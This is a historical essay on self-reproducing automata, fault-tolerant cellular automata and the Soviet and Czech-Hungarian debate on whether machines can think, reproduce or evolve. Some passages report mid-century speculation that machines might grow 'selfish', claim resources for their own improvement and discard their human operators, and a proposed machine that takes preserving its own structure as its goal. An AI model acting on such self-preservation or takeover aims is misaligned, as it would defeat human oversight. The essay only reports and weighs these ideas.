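Wünsch thought the largest gap was the origin of complexity. In all these models, the designer puts the first machine on the grid at time zero, already above the threshold, which leaves open how such a machine could have arisen. Wünsch suspected that this question was closely tied to whether automata can evolve. He expected practical uses and wondered what self-reproduction might add to the abilities of technical automata, but he did not consider in either his survey or his review whether such machines could be dangerous.

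### Growing automata in Novosibirsk and Moscow

Soviet mathematicians had begun work before Burks's edition appeared. Barzdiņš, at the Institute of Mathematics in Novosibirsk, published the four-page paper *Universality problems in the theory of growing automata* in 1964, and Kolmogorov presented it to the Academy of Sciences. A growing automaton can add new elements to itself as it runs, so its size has no fixed limit. The question of universality is whether a single growing automaton can do the work of all the others, as a universal Turing machine does for computation. Burks had used "growing automata" in the title of a 1960 paper, which may indicate a link to von Neumann's circle, but the phrase is natural enough that Barzdiņš could have arrived at it independently.

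In Moscow, Yuri Ofman studied how to simulate a self-reproducing automaton on a machine that does not grow. He had published *A universal automaton* (Ofman, 1965) with the Moscow Mathematical Society, and his next paper, *Simulation of a Self-Reproducing System on a Universal Automaton* (Ofman, 1966), describes a single universal automaton that can simulate any self-reproducing automaton that never has more than *n* stages. The universal automaton has *n* log² *n* stages, connected in succession. For *n* = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, that comes to 1,024 × 10², or about 100,000 stages.

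The journal received Ofman's paper in July 1965, before the 1966 book came out. The paper's title uses von Neumann's own term, so his work probably influenced Ofman. Ofman could have learned of it from the 1951 volume, the Russian lecture, someone else's account or one of the mimeographed copies, and the date doesn't show which.

The field kept growing in the Soviet Union, where cellular automata were usually called "homogeneous structures". *Об основных направлениях в теории однородных структур* (Kudryavtsev and Podkolzin, 1989) surveyed the main directions in the theory. Searching the Russian literature only for von Neumann's terms will miss much of this work.

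### Back to biology

In Japan, Motoyosi Sugita applied the theory of self-reproducing automata to the living cell, interpreting it in terms of molecular biology and relating information in organisms to physics and chemistry. Freitas and Merkle list his 1975 paper, the fifth in a series that treats the chemistry of living things as equivalent to a logical circuit.

By then the comparison was easy to make. DNA corresponds to the tape, the enzymes that duplicate it to the copying unit, and the machinery that makes proteins to the building unit. Seven years earlier, Wünsch had more cautiously called it plausible but debatable to regard nucleic acids as a passive and complete description of the organism. Sugita's debt to von Neumann is plain because the title names the theory, but biologists had not needed that theory. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann's design had little effect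 on genetics and molecular biology.

### Barricelli's number organisms

Barricelli, whose patterns of numbers ran at night on the Princeton computer, started from symbiogenesis rather than from von Neumann's theory. Symbiogenesis is the theory that the genes of a cell descend from organisms that once lived independently. Two Russian botanists, Konstantin Merezhkovsky and Boris Kozo-Polyansky, had introduced it early in the twentieth century. Barricelli was born in Rome to an Italian father and a Norwegian mother, moved to Norway in 1936 and taught physics in Oslo. He became interested in symbiogenesis in the late 1940s, tried it out by hand on graph paper, then applied to von Neumann's group because it had a computer.

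His world in Princeton was a ring of 512 squares, each either empty or holding a whole number between −40 and 40. In the simplest version, a number copies itself as many squares away as its own value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. A 5 in square 1 puts another 5 in square 6. A −3 in square 9 would also copy itself into square 6, and when two numbers collide like this, the rule creates a mutation by putting a different number there.

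The numbers therefore reproduced and passed on changes, but Barricelli was disappointed that this wasn't enough. He wrote that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", however long he continued.

He then changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number at a certain place nearby. Single numbers could no longer persist alone, and some formed groups whose members reproduced one another. Barricelli called these groups symbioorganisms. They exchanged material, repaired damage and suffered from parasites.

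After a few hundred generations, one kind usually filled the ring and nothing more happened. Barricelli avoided this by dividing the ring into four regions with slightly different rules and by running several worlds in parallel, exchanging sections between them every 200 or 500 generations. One run lasted 5,000 generations, though evolution slowed towards the end. When he set evolved organisms against one another, he found that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

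In 1959 and 1960 he extended this work on a larger IBM machine in New York, with a world of 3,072 squares. When two organisms competed for the same square, they now played a simple board game for it, and part of each organism's sequence of numbers served as its strategy. Play improved in several runs but not all, and in one run a parasite spread that could hardly play and depended on its host's skill.

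Barricelli's first results appeared in Italian in the journal *Methodos* in 1954, a year before Kemeny's article, and an expanded English version followed in the same journal in 1957. His idea arose independently of von Neumann's. He had begun the work by hand before he came to Princeton, though he owed his computer time there to von Neumann. His numbers could copy themselves from the start, so he took for granted the self-reproduction that von Neumann wanted to explain. Wünsch remarked that one could restate Barricelli's model as a cellular automaton, although Barricelli hadn't conceived it as one. The parasites among the numbers harmed only other numbers, and the Princeton experiments raised no question of control, because the organisms were entries in a computer's memory and Barricelli could switch them off.

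### Running the constructor

Umberto Pesavento was an Italian high-school student when he simulated von Neumann's machine. Renato Nobili directed the work and supplied the graphics. Freitas and Merkle report that Pesavento showed every function of the constructor working but could not run a complete reproduction. The tape that describes the machine is very long, and each signal has to travel up and down the arm that reads it.

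Tim Hutton later ran the program for a week on a 1.7 GHz computer. It began at thousands of steps per second, slowed to one step every five seconds, and had not got halfway along the tape. So Pesavento's 1995 publication is good evidence that the logic works and that the parts do what von Neumann and Burks intended. Faster software, which stores and reuses repeated patterns, has since made it possible to run the whole cycle.

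Pesavento's problem was computing time, not danger. Freitas and Merkle's survey does address danger, in discussing a suggestion by the researchers Claus Wilke and Christoph Adami that self-replicating robots might one day evolve without people and join the ecosystem. Freitas and Merkle reply that such robots would first have to find their own raw materials. They doubt that anyone would develop that ability or that the law would permit it, since it could threaten public safety. A pattern on a grid doesn't have to find raw materials, because there is already a cell everywhere it might build.

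### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's constructor cannot repair itself. The Swedish theorist Lars Löfgren studied self-repairing automata in the early 1960s, and the Embryonics project in Lausanne later built circuits that test and repair themselves. Von Neumann's paper in *Automata Studies* addresses the more basic question of whether a machine can keep working correctly when every part of it, including the parts that do the checking, sometimes fails. Soviet readers had access to the paper from 1956.

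Take a part that gives the wrong signal once in a hundred times. Run three copies of it and let a fourth part, the voter, pass on whatever at least two of them report. If the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about once in 3,400 times. But the voter can fail too, and if it also errs once in a hundred times, the final answer is wrong in 1.03% of cases, slightly more often than with one part and no vote.

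Voting is useful because it stops errors from accumulating. Send a signal through a hundred such parts in a row, each of which reverses it once in a hundred times, and it arrives wrong about 43% of the time. Now let every step be a vote on three independently computed copies. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voter errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

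For ε = 0.01, the error settles at 1.03% however long the chain is. The method works as long as ε is below one sixth. Above that, repeated voting drives the error towards one half, and the output carries no information.

Three independent copies at the last step need nine at the step before and 27 before that, so a hundred steps would take an impossible number of parts. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of many wires carrying the same signal. Voters take their inputs from wires chosen at random across the bundle, and the bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its wires are on. Errors still occur, but only in a small share of the wires. The number of parts grows in proportion to the width of the bundle, though good reliability requires bundles thousands of wires wide.

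### Can a grid remember one bit for ever?

A cellular automaton has no bundles or random wiring, since each cell is connected only to its neighbours. Suppose every cell starts at 0 and has a small chance of taking the wrong state at each step. Will the grid still hold mostly 0s however long it runs, and would a grid that started with all 1s keep mostly 1s?

An ordinary majority vote among a cell and its four neighbours fails to correct a square block of wrong cells, because even a corner cell of the block has two wrong neighbours, which gives the wrong value a three-to-two majority.

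The Moscow mathematician Andrei Toom solved this problem in papers of 1974 and 1980 by making the vote asymmetric. Each cell takes the majority of three cells: itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Consider a block of two by two wrong cells. The north-eastern cell changes first because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The cells to its west and south then also have correct neighbours to the north and east, so they change at the second step. The last cell changes at the third. Any finite block disappears from one corner inwards, in a time roughly proportional to its width.

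Toom proved that this is enough even if errors never stop, provided they are rare enough. A grid that starts with all 0s or all 1s then keeps a large majority of its starting value for ever, even if the errors favour one of the two values. Toom's rule uses the same three-copy vote, with neighbouring cells as the copies and no central voter that could fail.

A single row of cells is much harder to protect, because a cell near the end of a long stretch of errors has no local information about which side is wrong. Many experts believed that every such row must eventually lose all information about its starting state. In 1978 the Hungarian mathematician Péter Gács and his Soviet colleagues Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published a rule that removes any finite stretch of errors from a row. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its first and third neighbours on one side. A cell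 holding a 0 uses the neighbours on one side, and a cell holding a 1 uses those on the other. They proved that the rule corrects the errors once new ones stop occurring, which is a weaker result than Toom's.

In a short paper the same year, Kurdyumov outlined a row of cells that would withstand continuing errors, and Gács gave a full construction in 1986. Gács grouped the cells into colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of a larger automaton of the same kind, whose cells again form colonies, and so on without end. Every level repairs bursts of errors too large for the level below. If the errors are rare enough, the row can store information and compute with it indefinitely. The construction requires cells with a very large number of states and an extremely low error rate. Gács published a more general version in 2001, in a paper of more than 200 pages.

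His construction and von Neumann's share more than the subject of errors. When a burst of errors destroys a colony, neighbouring colonies can grow into the damaged area and rebuild its structure, which comes close to the self-repair that von Neumann's constructor lacks. The automaton also has to contain the rules for simulating itself, and it does so without an infinite regress, as von Neumann's constructor does with its description tape.

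Toom, Kurdyumov and Gács asked whether information survives random faults. Their theorems bear on Moore's advice against letting artificial plants evolve, although they do not concern machines that escape control. A grid that corrects its own errors would also correct most errors on a description tape, so its machines could copy themselves faithfully for a very long time. They would rarely produce the inheritable mutations that von Neumann wanted self-reproduction to include.

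## The Computer and the Brain abroad

Von Neumann's bundles of wires resemble nerves more than computer wiring. He compared nerves and computers directly in his last book, *The Computer and the Brain*. Early in 1955, Yale University invited him to lecture there the following spring. His wife Klara recalls in the book's preface, excerpted in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, that he agreed to come for only a week because he had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. Cancer kept him from giving the lectures or finishing the manuscript, and Yale published what he had written. Translations came out before the full theory of self-reproduction did, so it matters what a foreign reader could learn from this book alone.

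### Slow parts, and very many of them

Von Neumann (1958) begins by treating the nerve cell, or neuron, as a switch. It either sends a standard pulse or stays silent. A neuron that fires only when two pulses arrive together performs the logical operation "and", while one that needs only a single pulse performs "or". On this first view the nervous system is digital, so he could compare its parts with vacuum tubes and transistors:

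| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it can respond normally again | about 0.015 seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | The machine, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Space per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | The neuron, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts for a transistor, 5 to 10 for a tube | The neuron, by 10⁸ or more |
| Precision | about 2 decimal places | 8 to 12 decimal places | The machine |

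Von Neumann estimated the volume and power use of a neuron by dividing the brain's totals, about one litre and 10 watts, by its 10¹⁰ neurons. The brain's advantage in size divided by its disadvantage in speed is about 10⁴, so a given volume of brain performs about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as the same volume of 1950s electronics.

Von Neumann expected large brains to work in parallel because they have many slow parts, and large computers to work mostly in series because they have a few fast ones. According to Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a conventional serial computer built from parts as slow as neurons would take aeons to do calculations that the brain performs routinely.

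Von Neumann warned that his factor of 10⁴ was too simple. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so they can't run in parallel. Doing parallel work in series takes more memory, because the machine must store intermediate results.

### Why the brain's language is not mathematics

A neuron is only roughly a switch. It may receive hundreds of inputs, and whether it fires can depend on where and when the pulses arrive. The body also mixes digital pulses with continuous quantities. For example, a pulse makes a muscle contract, and the contraction, which varies by degree, sets off further pulses that travel back to the brain.

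The Czech mathematician Jiří Kopřiva took much of the material in *Automaty a mozek* ("Automata and the Brain", 1962) from von Neumann. He used blood pressure as an example of how nerves encode a continuous quantity by how often they fire. The nerve fires every 8 milliseconds (125 times a second) at high pressure and every 14 milliseconds (about 71 times a second) at a lower pressure.

By sending numbers this way, the nervous system gives up precision for reliability. If a nerve sends the number 100 as a hundred pulses and one goes missing, the message becomes 99. A computer writes 100 in binary as 1100100, and if the first digit goes missing, the message becomes 36. Von Neumann says that meaning in the nervous system lies in "the statistical properties of the message" rather than in the exact position of each mark (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann's*).

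Low precision limits how long a calculation can be. If every multiplication came out 1% too high, the result after a hundred of them would be 2.7 times too large. Computers carry ten or twelve decimal places to keep such errors small, but the brain apparently can't. Von Neumann inferred that the brain doesn't work through long chains of arithmetic, and that its internal language must have "less logical and arithmetical depth" than ordinary mathematics, where depth means the number of steps that have to follow one another. Boing Boing's *Historian among futurists* (2005) quotes this conclusion from an essay by the historian George Dyson, along with Ulam's question about why anyone should be so sure that mathematical logic corresponds to the way people think.

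Von Neumann allowed that relationships between the pulses on different nerve fibres might also carry information, in which case the brain's precision could be better than the firing rate of one fibre suggests. His conclusion concerns how the brain works, not what computers can do. A fast digital machine can imitate a slow, imprecise, parallel one if given suitable instructions.

His estimate of human memory has held up less well. He assumed that the brain never forgets and that each neuron takes in 14 bits a second, which gave a total memory of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits over sixty years. Kopřiva noted that other authors put the figure at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and Ray Kurzweil, in his foreword to the 2012 edition, rejects the assumption that people remember everything.

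The book contains none of the theory of self-reproduction and no prediction that machines will take over. The heading closest to self-reproduction in its contents list is "Role of the Genetic Mechanism in the Above Context". The context is the mixture of digital and analogue parts, and genes appear there as another example.

### The translations

The Russian translation appeared in 1960 in the first volume of *Kibernetichesky sbornik*, a Moscow series of translated papers on cybernetics. Kopřiva's list of references confirms this, as well as the 1960 date of the Moscow volume with Turing's essay and the 1948 lecture. Russian readers therefore got the comparison with the brain and the account of self-reproduction in the same year, but in separate publications.

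The Budapest publisher Gondolat published the Hungarian translation, *A számológép és az agy*, in 1964. It has 131 pages and came out a year before Hungary's first volume of von Neumann's essays. A library catalogue in Szeged confirms the edition and lists a review of it by Sándor Székely, *Neumann János*. Székely had written about von Neumann's self-reproducing machines in 1963.

In 2023 the editors of Neumann's selected writings changed the Hungarian title of *The Computer and the Brain*, replacing *számológép* ("calculating machine") with *számítógép*, the modern word for a computer. This was one of the changes they made to match their translation of the EDVAC report. Anyone who searches older Hungarian writing for the modern title will miss references to the book.

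Bibliographies also list German (1960), Polish (1963), Japanese (1964), Chinese (1965) and French (1992) editions. These dates are less certain than the Russian and Hungarian ones, which rest on a citation from the time or a catalogue entry. If the listed dates are right, most of the translations preceded Burks's 1966 edition of the full theory.

### Can machines think, or only imitate?

Readers in Czechoslovakia and Hungary asked whether the similar functions of neurons and electronic switches imply that a machine can think, or only that it can imitate some of what the brain does. Von Neumann's comparison of the two leaves this question open.

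The question was politically awkward because in the early 1950s some Marxist philosophers had dismissed cybernetics as a pseudoscience that reduced higher "forms of motion", such as thought, to lower ones. By the 1960s that view had few defenders left, but most writers still wanted to keep some difference between people and machines.

Kopřiva tried to take a middle position. He considered it unscientific to deny every likeness between brain and machine, since both are material. But he held that machines do not think, because thought has content and does not consist of replacing one formula with another. He cited the Soviet logician Sofya Yanovskaya, who had written the preface to the Russian volume containing Turing's essay and von Neumann's lecture. She pointed out that even if a machine imitates some mental work by following rules, this doesn't prove that people do the same work by following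 rules. She was right, but her point doesn't show that machines can't think.

Kopřiva's other argument is weaker. Mathematicians had proved that no mechanical procedure can solve certain classes of problem, and he concluded that no single procedure could cover all human thought. To support that conclusion, he would also have had to show that people can solve those problems.

Kopřiva also rated the brain more favorably than von Neumann had. Von Neumann estimated that electronic parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times as fast as the brain's, but Kopřiva used a factor of only about 1,000, partly because computers do not run their tubes at full speed. This raises the brain's overall advantage from a factor of ten thousand to a million.

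Kopřiva himself reported the best evidence against his position. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any process that can be described exactly in a finite number of words. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can describe thinking in that way. Von Neumann had doubts about this in his 1948 lecture, and Kopřiva illustrated them with triangles. People recognise a triangle even if its sides are crooked or it consists only of shading, and nobody can list all the variants. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring diagram of the part of the brain that has it. If so, an engineer could still copy that finite structure, even though there would be no short rule to program.

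In Hungary, Szvetlana Benedikt credited machines with more ability. Her *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* ("On Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics", 1961) describes computers in the United States that learned to run smelting furnaces. For several months, such a computer recorded the crew's actions and the furnace's responses and used the data to fill in numbers missing from its control program. It could then run the furnace alone, with a program that its programmer had not known in advance. Benedikt also quoted the Soviet engineer Vadim Trapeznikov, who thought that a machine might one day construct scientific theories.

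Even so, she held that no machine could ever replace a person completely. She argued that the world has endlessly many properties, and a machine can deal only with those its basic program covers. No programmer could list them all, whereas nothing fixes in advance what a human mind can come to know. Her furnace example is awkward for this argument, because it shows that a programmer need not list everything if the machine can learn. She replied that people still decide what the machine learns from and what counts as success.

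Székely published an article under the same title two years later. His *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (1963) rejects both extremes. Turing had proposed calling a machine a thinker if its answers could pass for a person's. Székely objected that by such a loose standard an automatic traffic signal, a sunflower or a well-organised library might count as thinking. But he also rejected the old argument about forms of motion. He argued that very different structures can share a function, since a crane and a hand can both lift things.

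He himself granted, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build every brain function that science has discovered. The machine would then have those functions and whatever follows from them, but the human brain keeps developing new ways of thinking. The machine would therefore stay behind unless people knew everything about the brain and its relation to the world. For this reason he advised against naming any particular task as impossible for machines, since they had so far passed every such limit.

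Székely's argument works only if machines cannot improve beyond what people put into them, and he knew a reason to doubt that. He had defined a machine as something that people "ultimately" design, adding the qualifier because von Neumann had shown that one machine can build another. In a footnote he raised the complexity threshold and the possibility that a series of machines above it might keep developing. He wrote that this might put the whole problem in a new light but did not pursue it.

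Székely took this directly from the 1951 edition of von Neumann's lecture. He also reported a simpler scheme that the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár had worked out in 1962. Kalmár started with two identical copying machines and placed one in front of the other as a model. The working machine makes two copies, so each new machine has a twin to use as its model. This scheme needs no description tape. It could also avoid von Neumann's objection to copying by inspection, because the model could stay switched off.

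The fullest Hungarian case for thinking machines came later, in András Gáspár's *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* (1976), an essay on the preconceptions behind denials of machine thought. Gáspár writes that he first set out to prove such thought impossible but changed his mind when he found that none of the arguments held up. He usually answered them by applying the same reasoning to something else. Some writers had said that a computer doesn't think and that a person only thinks better with its help. Gáspár replied that, by the same reasoning, an aeroplane doesn't fly and a person only flies better with one. Others had said that a machine's first program already contains everything it will ever work out, and he replied that a baby would then already know everything it will ever learn.

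Gáspár argued that thinking is something the brain does, and that another structure could do it if it had the right organisation, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. Scientists would first work out how the brain is organised, engineers would build something organised in the same way, and teachers would educate it. He thought that calling this impossible in principle meant saying that science can never understand the brain, which no Marxist could accept. His argument answers Benedikt and Székely well, because a machine that learns as people do would not be limited to what its builders knew. But Gáspár had no example of such a machine, and he acknowledged that artificial-intelligence research was taking quite different routes, which he did not try to judge.

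### Where the fear of takeover came from

Czech and Hungarian authors were discussing machines that escape human control before the Hungarian translation of von Neumann's book appeared, and they did not get the idea from the book. Kopřiva opened his article with warnings that clever automata might rule or exterminate humanity, which he blamed on the sensational Western press. He suspected that Western governments encouraged such stories to make people believe that capitalist countries had a technical and military lead.

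Székely cited the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and the French writer Pierre de Latil, quoting both from a 1958 article by the Soviet author E. A. Arab-Ogly. Ashby imagined a machine that would give political and economic instructions that the people obeying it could not understand. According to Székely, these authors foresaw machines that would grow "selfish", claim the largest budgets for their own improvement and finally realise that they no longer needed the people who served them. He attributed such visions to the gloom of a bourgeoisie in crisis. Gáspár later wrote that society would presumably stop developing robots if they became dangerous, and added a question mark in brackets.

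The book could still have contributed to the fear that machines will outthink people, because it let readers compare the two in numbers. In 1958 von Neumann's calculation favoured the brain by a factor of 10⁴. By 2000, when Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote a foreword to the second edition, microchips had eliminated the neuron's advantage in size, and electronics was faster by a factor of nearly 10⁷. Repeating the calculation with the new figures would no longer give the brain the advantage von Neumann found.

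The fear of machines that multiply depends on the idea of a self-reproducing machine, which readers could find only in the 1948 lecture or through someone who had read it. Czech readers had such a guide by 1962 in Kopřiva's article, which used the Russian translation of the lecture to explain the three units, the copied program, inherited mutations and the threshold. He told readers to picture the building unit as an automated production line, or even a whole computer-controlled factory. He saw bulky parts, high power consumption and frequent errors as obstacles. The warnings about rebellious automata appear on his first page and the self-copying factory eight pages later, but he never connected the two.

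## Can machines evolve? Kolmogorov and the Soviet discussion

A year before Kopřiva explained the self-copying factory to Czech readers, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (1903–1987), best known for formulating the axioms of probability theory, told a Moscow audience that machines could in principle reproduce and evolve. His lecture, "Automata and Life", started an argument that was still going on in 1968. Participants disagreed sharply about whether a machine could think or want anything, but much less about whether it could reproduce.

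### The quarrel before the lecture

In the early 1950s, Soviet critics dismissed cybernetics as a pseudoscience and, as *From Idea to Reality* recounts, charged that it reflected the bourgeoisie's wish to replace workers, who might revolt, with machines. The armed forces needed computers, however, and Pospelov credits military men with all the first unclassified Soviet books on cybernetics, computing and programming. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council for cybernetics under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral. Authors could now defend the subject openly, provided they showed that it agreed with Marxism.

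In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko argued in a Moscow philosophy journal that a machine cannot think, because it has no aims, needs or criteria of its own. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, first published in Russian in 1960, replied by outlining a machine that sets its own goals. A person writes one general procedure for it. The machine applies this procedure to data from artificial senses and stored human knowledge, generates several possible programs of action and picks the best by a built-in criterion. Their example of a criterion was preserving the machine's own structure. They didn't discuss what such a machine might do to people who interfered with it.

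Andryushchenko answered that needs come from metabolism. An organism cut off from its surroundings dies, but a computer keeps its structure when nobody is using it, and isolation is even the best way to keep it safe. A toy that steers round obstacles isn't avoiding pain, and its builder could just as well have made it ram them for ever. This was a fair description of the machines of 1960. Andryushchenko also considered two ideas that came closer to living things. One was an imagined device that follows the sun to charge its batteries, but Andryushchenko replied that it keeps its structure when cut off and works again once recharged. The other was I. A. Poletaev's comparison of metabolism with replacing a machine's worn-out tubes, which Andryushchenko rejected because an organism chemically changes what it takes in.

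### "Automata and Life"

Kolmogorov gave his lecture on 6 April 1961, six days before Yuri Gagarin's flight into space. He had intended it for research staff and graduate students in the mathematics faculty of Moscow State University, but it turned into a public event. He raised three questions, which he said people asked very often:

- Can machines reproduce, and can they evolve in the process into machines more perfect than the originals?
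- Can machines have emotions?
- Can machines want things, and set themselves problems that their builders did not give them?

His argument for answering yes has four premises:

1. Living and thinking beings are material systems of finite complexity.
2. Whether a system is alive or thinks depends on what it does, not on what it consists of.
3. A system of very many simple digital elements can have properties that no single element has.
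4. Nobody has found a reason in principle why people could not build a system that does what living and thinking beings do.

Kolmogorov concluded that people could create living and thinking beings artificially, including ones that reproduce and evolve. He thought a materialist had no grounds for denying this, and he offered "Materialism—It Is Wonderful!" as a motto for the lecture. He counted himself among the boldest cyberneticists, though the US Army's English translation renders "boldest" as "extremely desperate".

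Kolmogorov defended finite complexity against an argument based on problems that no mechanical procedure can solve, the same argument Kopřiva would use a year later. He replied that it works only if a human being can answer every question and carry out calculations of unlimited length. By that standard, humans can't think either. To meet it, he joked, humanity would have to settle the stars and pass its unfinished calculations down from generation to generation.

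Kolmogorov wanted to define life by what it does, so he had to go beyond Friedrich Engels, who had called it the mode of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov said this definition was right as long as people knew only life on Earth. But space travellers might meet intelligent beings built quite differently, perhaps like a mould spread over rocks, and would have to judge them by their behaviour. He therefore proposed that any material system with which one can sensibly discuss current science or literature should count as thinking.

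Kolmogorov thought that a slalom skier's brain most likely uses a discrete mechanism to produce the smooth curve of the skier's track. This answered the obvious objection to digital elements, that living movement is continuous while a computer works in steps. He also remarked that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. A skier processes more information in ten seconds than people do in many activities that seem more intellectual, so a model of consciousness alone might need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

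He did recognise one hard limit on both people and machines, which is that some problems have too many possibilities to check one by one. Three on-off switches have 8 combinations of positions, and there are 2⁸ = 256 different rules for responding to them, which a patient person could write out. Five switches have 32 combinations and 2³² rules, or more than four billion. With more switches, the number soon becomes too large for any computer, however advanced, ever to search exhaustively. Kolmogorov did not connect this with machine evolution, but it implies that a machine could not find a better design for its offspring by trying every possible one.

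Selection is a way round that difficulty, and Kolmogorov discussed it in living things. He thought the common definition of cybernetics, as the study of systems that have a purpose, was too narrow because it leaves out how purposes arise. Heredity seems to have the purpose of preserving and improving a species, yet nobody set that purpose. It emerged from ordinary cause and effect, as unsuitable copies died out and better ones multiplied. He wanted cybernetics to study this process in general, without the details of chemistry, energy supply or engineering. Soviet specialists in automatic control later took up part of that programme. Rozonoer and Sedykh (1979), in *On evolution mechanisms of self-reproducing systems. I*, treated evolution as a technical subject.

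The argument's weak point is its fourth premise. Living things prove that some material systems reproduce and evolve, but not that a machine made of electronic or mechanical parts can. Failure to find an obstacle is only modest evidence that none exists. The argument also lacks a design that anyone could check. Von Neumann had already provided one for reproduction, but Kolmogorov did not use it.

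### His warnings to fellow enthusiasts

Kolmogorov also warned that popular books exaggerated what cybernetics had achieved, citing machines that "compose". Such a machine stores about seventy songs or hymns. Given four notes, it searches the stored songs for the same four in the same order, picks one of the matches at random and adds the note that follows. It then repeats the search with the last four notes. If it matched seven notes instead of four, it would almost always find only one song and copy it out to the end. If it matched two, there would be so many matches that the result would be cacophony. Kolmogorov objected that this imitates only the outward features of music, and that to go further, researchers would have to find out how a being that needs music differs from one that doesn't.

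He saw a similar gap in research on the mind. Cyberneticists studied conditioned reflexes, the simplest form of learning, and formal logic, which is among the most advanced human achievements. They had hardly studied anything in between, including the control of skilled movements and the vague first stage of a mathematician's work, before there is anything to calculate. He was also impatient with colleagues who ignored older sciences. When a speaker at a Moscow meeting declared that medicine now belonged to specialists in automatic control, because the body runs on cycles that differential equations describe, Kolmogorov answered that these specialists would have to learn medicine first.

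These warnings concern how soon such machines might come, not whether they are possible. But they do weaken any suggestion that evolving machines were close, because people could not yet build a machine that wanted something if they could not say what makes a being want it.

### "Man alone will stand near the cradle"

The lecture worried people in authority before it reached print. Kolmogorov's assistant Natalya Rychkova had prepared a popular account for the magazine *Tekhnika — molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth"), and Berg asked for an explanation. Kolmogorov replied that the unease came from his own theses, not from any fault in Rychkova's account. The magazine had agreed to heed the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, if he considered publication inadmissible. Kolmogorov sent a copy to Berg's deputy, Aleksei Lyapunov, and added in a note that he doubted whether he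 should have included his thesis about exaggeration. He had written that point for discussion among cyberneticists, and perhaps feared that opponents would use it.

The account appeared in October and November 1961. Berg was the most powerful patron of cybernetics in the Soviet Union, but he did not accept Kolmogorov's conclusion. In 1962 he wrote that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think.

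The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky replied to Kolmogorov in the same magazine in 1962. The Prague philosopher Ladislav Tondl summarised the dispute for Czech readers in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics", 1963). Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky granted that automata would be able to do more and more, but expected them to become less like people in the process. Tondl illustrated the point with aircraft. The first ones imitated birds more closely than jets do, and engineers improved them by giving up the imitation.

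Tondl thought the two sides meant different things. Kolmogorov meant the function of a process, and his critics meant the material and method that carry it out. An artificial kidney has the "same properties" as a natural one if a surgeon can rely on it during an operation, whatever it looks like inside. Tondl included reproduction among the abilities that need this distinction. A machine can plausibly "reproduce" if the word means only that a working copy appears at the end, but not if it means growing from a cell, because that definition excludes machines from the start.

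He also questioned Kolmogorov's confidence that science would one day define will, thought and emotion exactly. Chemists never exactly defined phlogiston, the substance that supposedly escaped from burning things, because they gave up the concept. Some everyday words for the mind might be abandoned too. This is a good objection to the questions about emotions and desires, but it hardly affects the one about reproduction, since anyone can check whether a machine has built another that works.

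The fullest reply came from Arnošt Kolman, a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences. His essay appeared directly after Kolmogorov's lecture in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968), a Moscow collection he co-edited. The essay's chapter heading was a claim that a machine cannot live and mould cannot think. Kolman compared Kolmogorov's side with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French author of *Man a Machine*, who had been right that life depends on physical processes but wrong that it is nothing more. In Kolman's view, a new quality appears when matter becomes alive, and adding more electronic parts does not produce it.

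Yet Kolman conceded nearly everything on Kolmogorov's first question. He dismissed as narrow-minded any definition of a machine as something only people make, which would mean that a machine could never make another. He expected that devices might fairly soon model metabolism, growth and self-reproduction. He insisted only that they would not be alive, and that machines able to reproduce and improve themselves would have these abilities because "in the final analysis" a designer had given them. Man alone, he wrote, would always "stand near the cradle". He also quoted Kolmogorov's own encyclopedia article on cybernetics, in which Kolmogorov had written that machines only carry out auxiliary operations for human purposes.

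The argument from the designer holds for the first machine but fails for a distant descendant if copying errors can change the instructions and some changed machines leave more offspring than others. In that case, the designer gave the machines the ability to vary but did not choose which variations survived. Kolmogorov's account of heredity contains the answer to Kolman, since it describes purposes that arise without anyone setting them. But Kolmogorov applied it to organisms and never spelled it out for machines.

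### What changed between 1961 and 1968

Kolmogorov gave two more lectures on the subject in 1962, so several texts now go by similar names. *From Idea to Reality* compares the main ones:

| Version | Origin | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Automata and Life", 1961 | First lecture | Asks whether evolution can lead to machines "of a higher degree of perfection" |
| "Life and Thinking as Special Forms of the Existence of Matter", 1964 | All three lectures | Adds material from the two 1962 lectures, on life and thought as forms of matter and on using cybernetics to study them |
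| "Automata and Life", 1968 | First lecture, in Rychkova's popular account | Asks whether the new machines can be "significantly more advanced"; spells out the emotions as joy, sadness, dissatisfaction and wanting |

One change was made even earlier. According to Rychkova, Kolmogorov originally asked in his abstract whether machines could "think and experience emotions", but the question printed in 1961 was only about emotions. The printed version kept the thesis about thinking machines, so the change did not hide his opinion.

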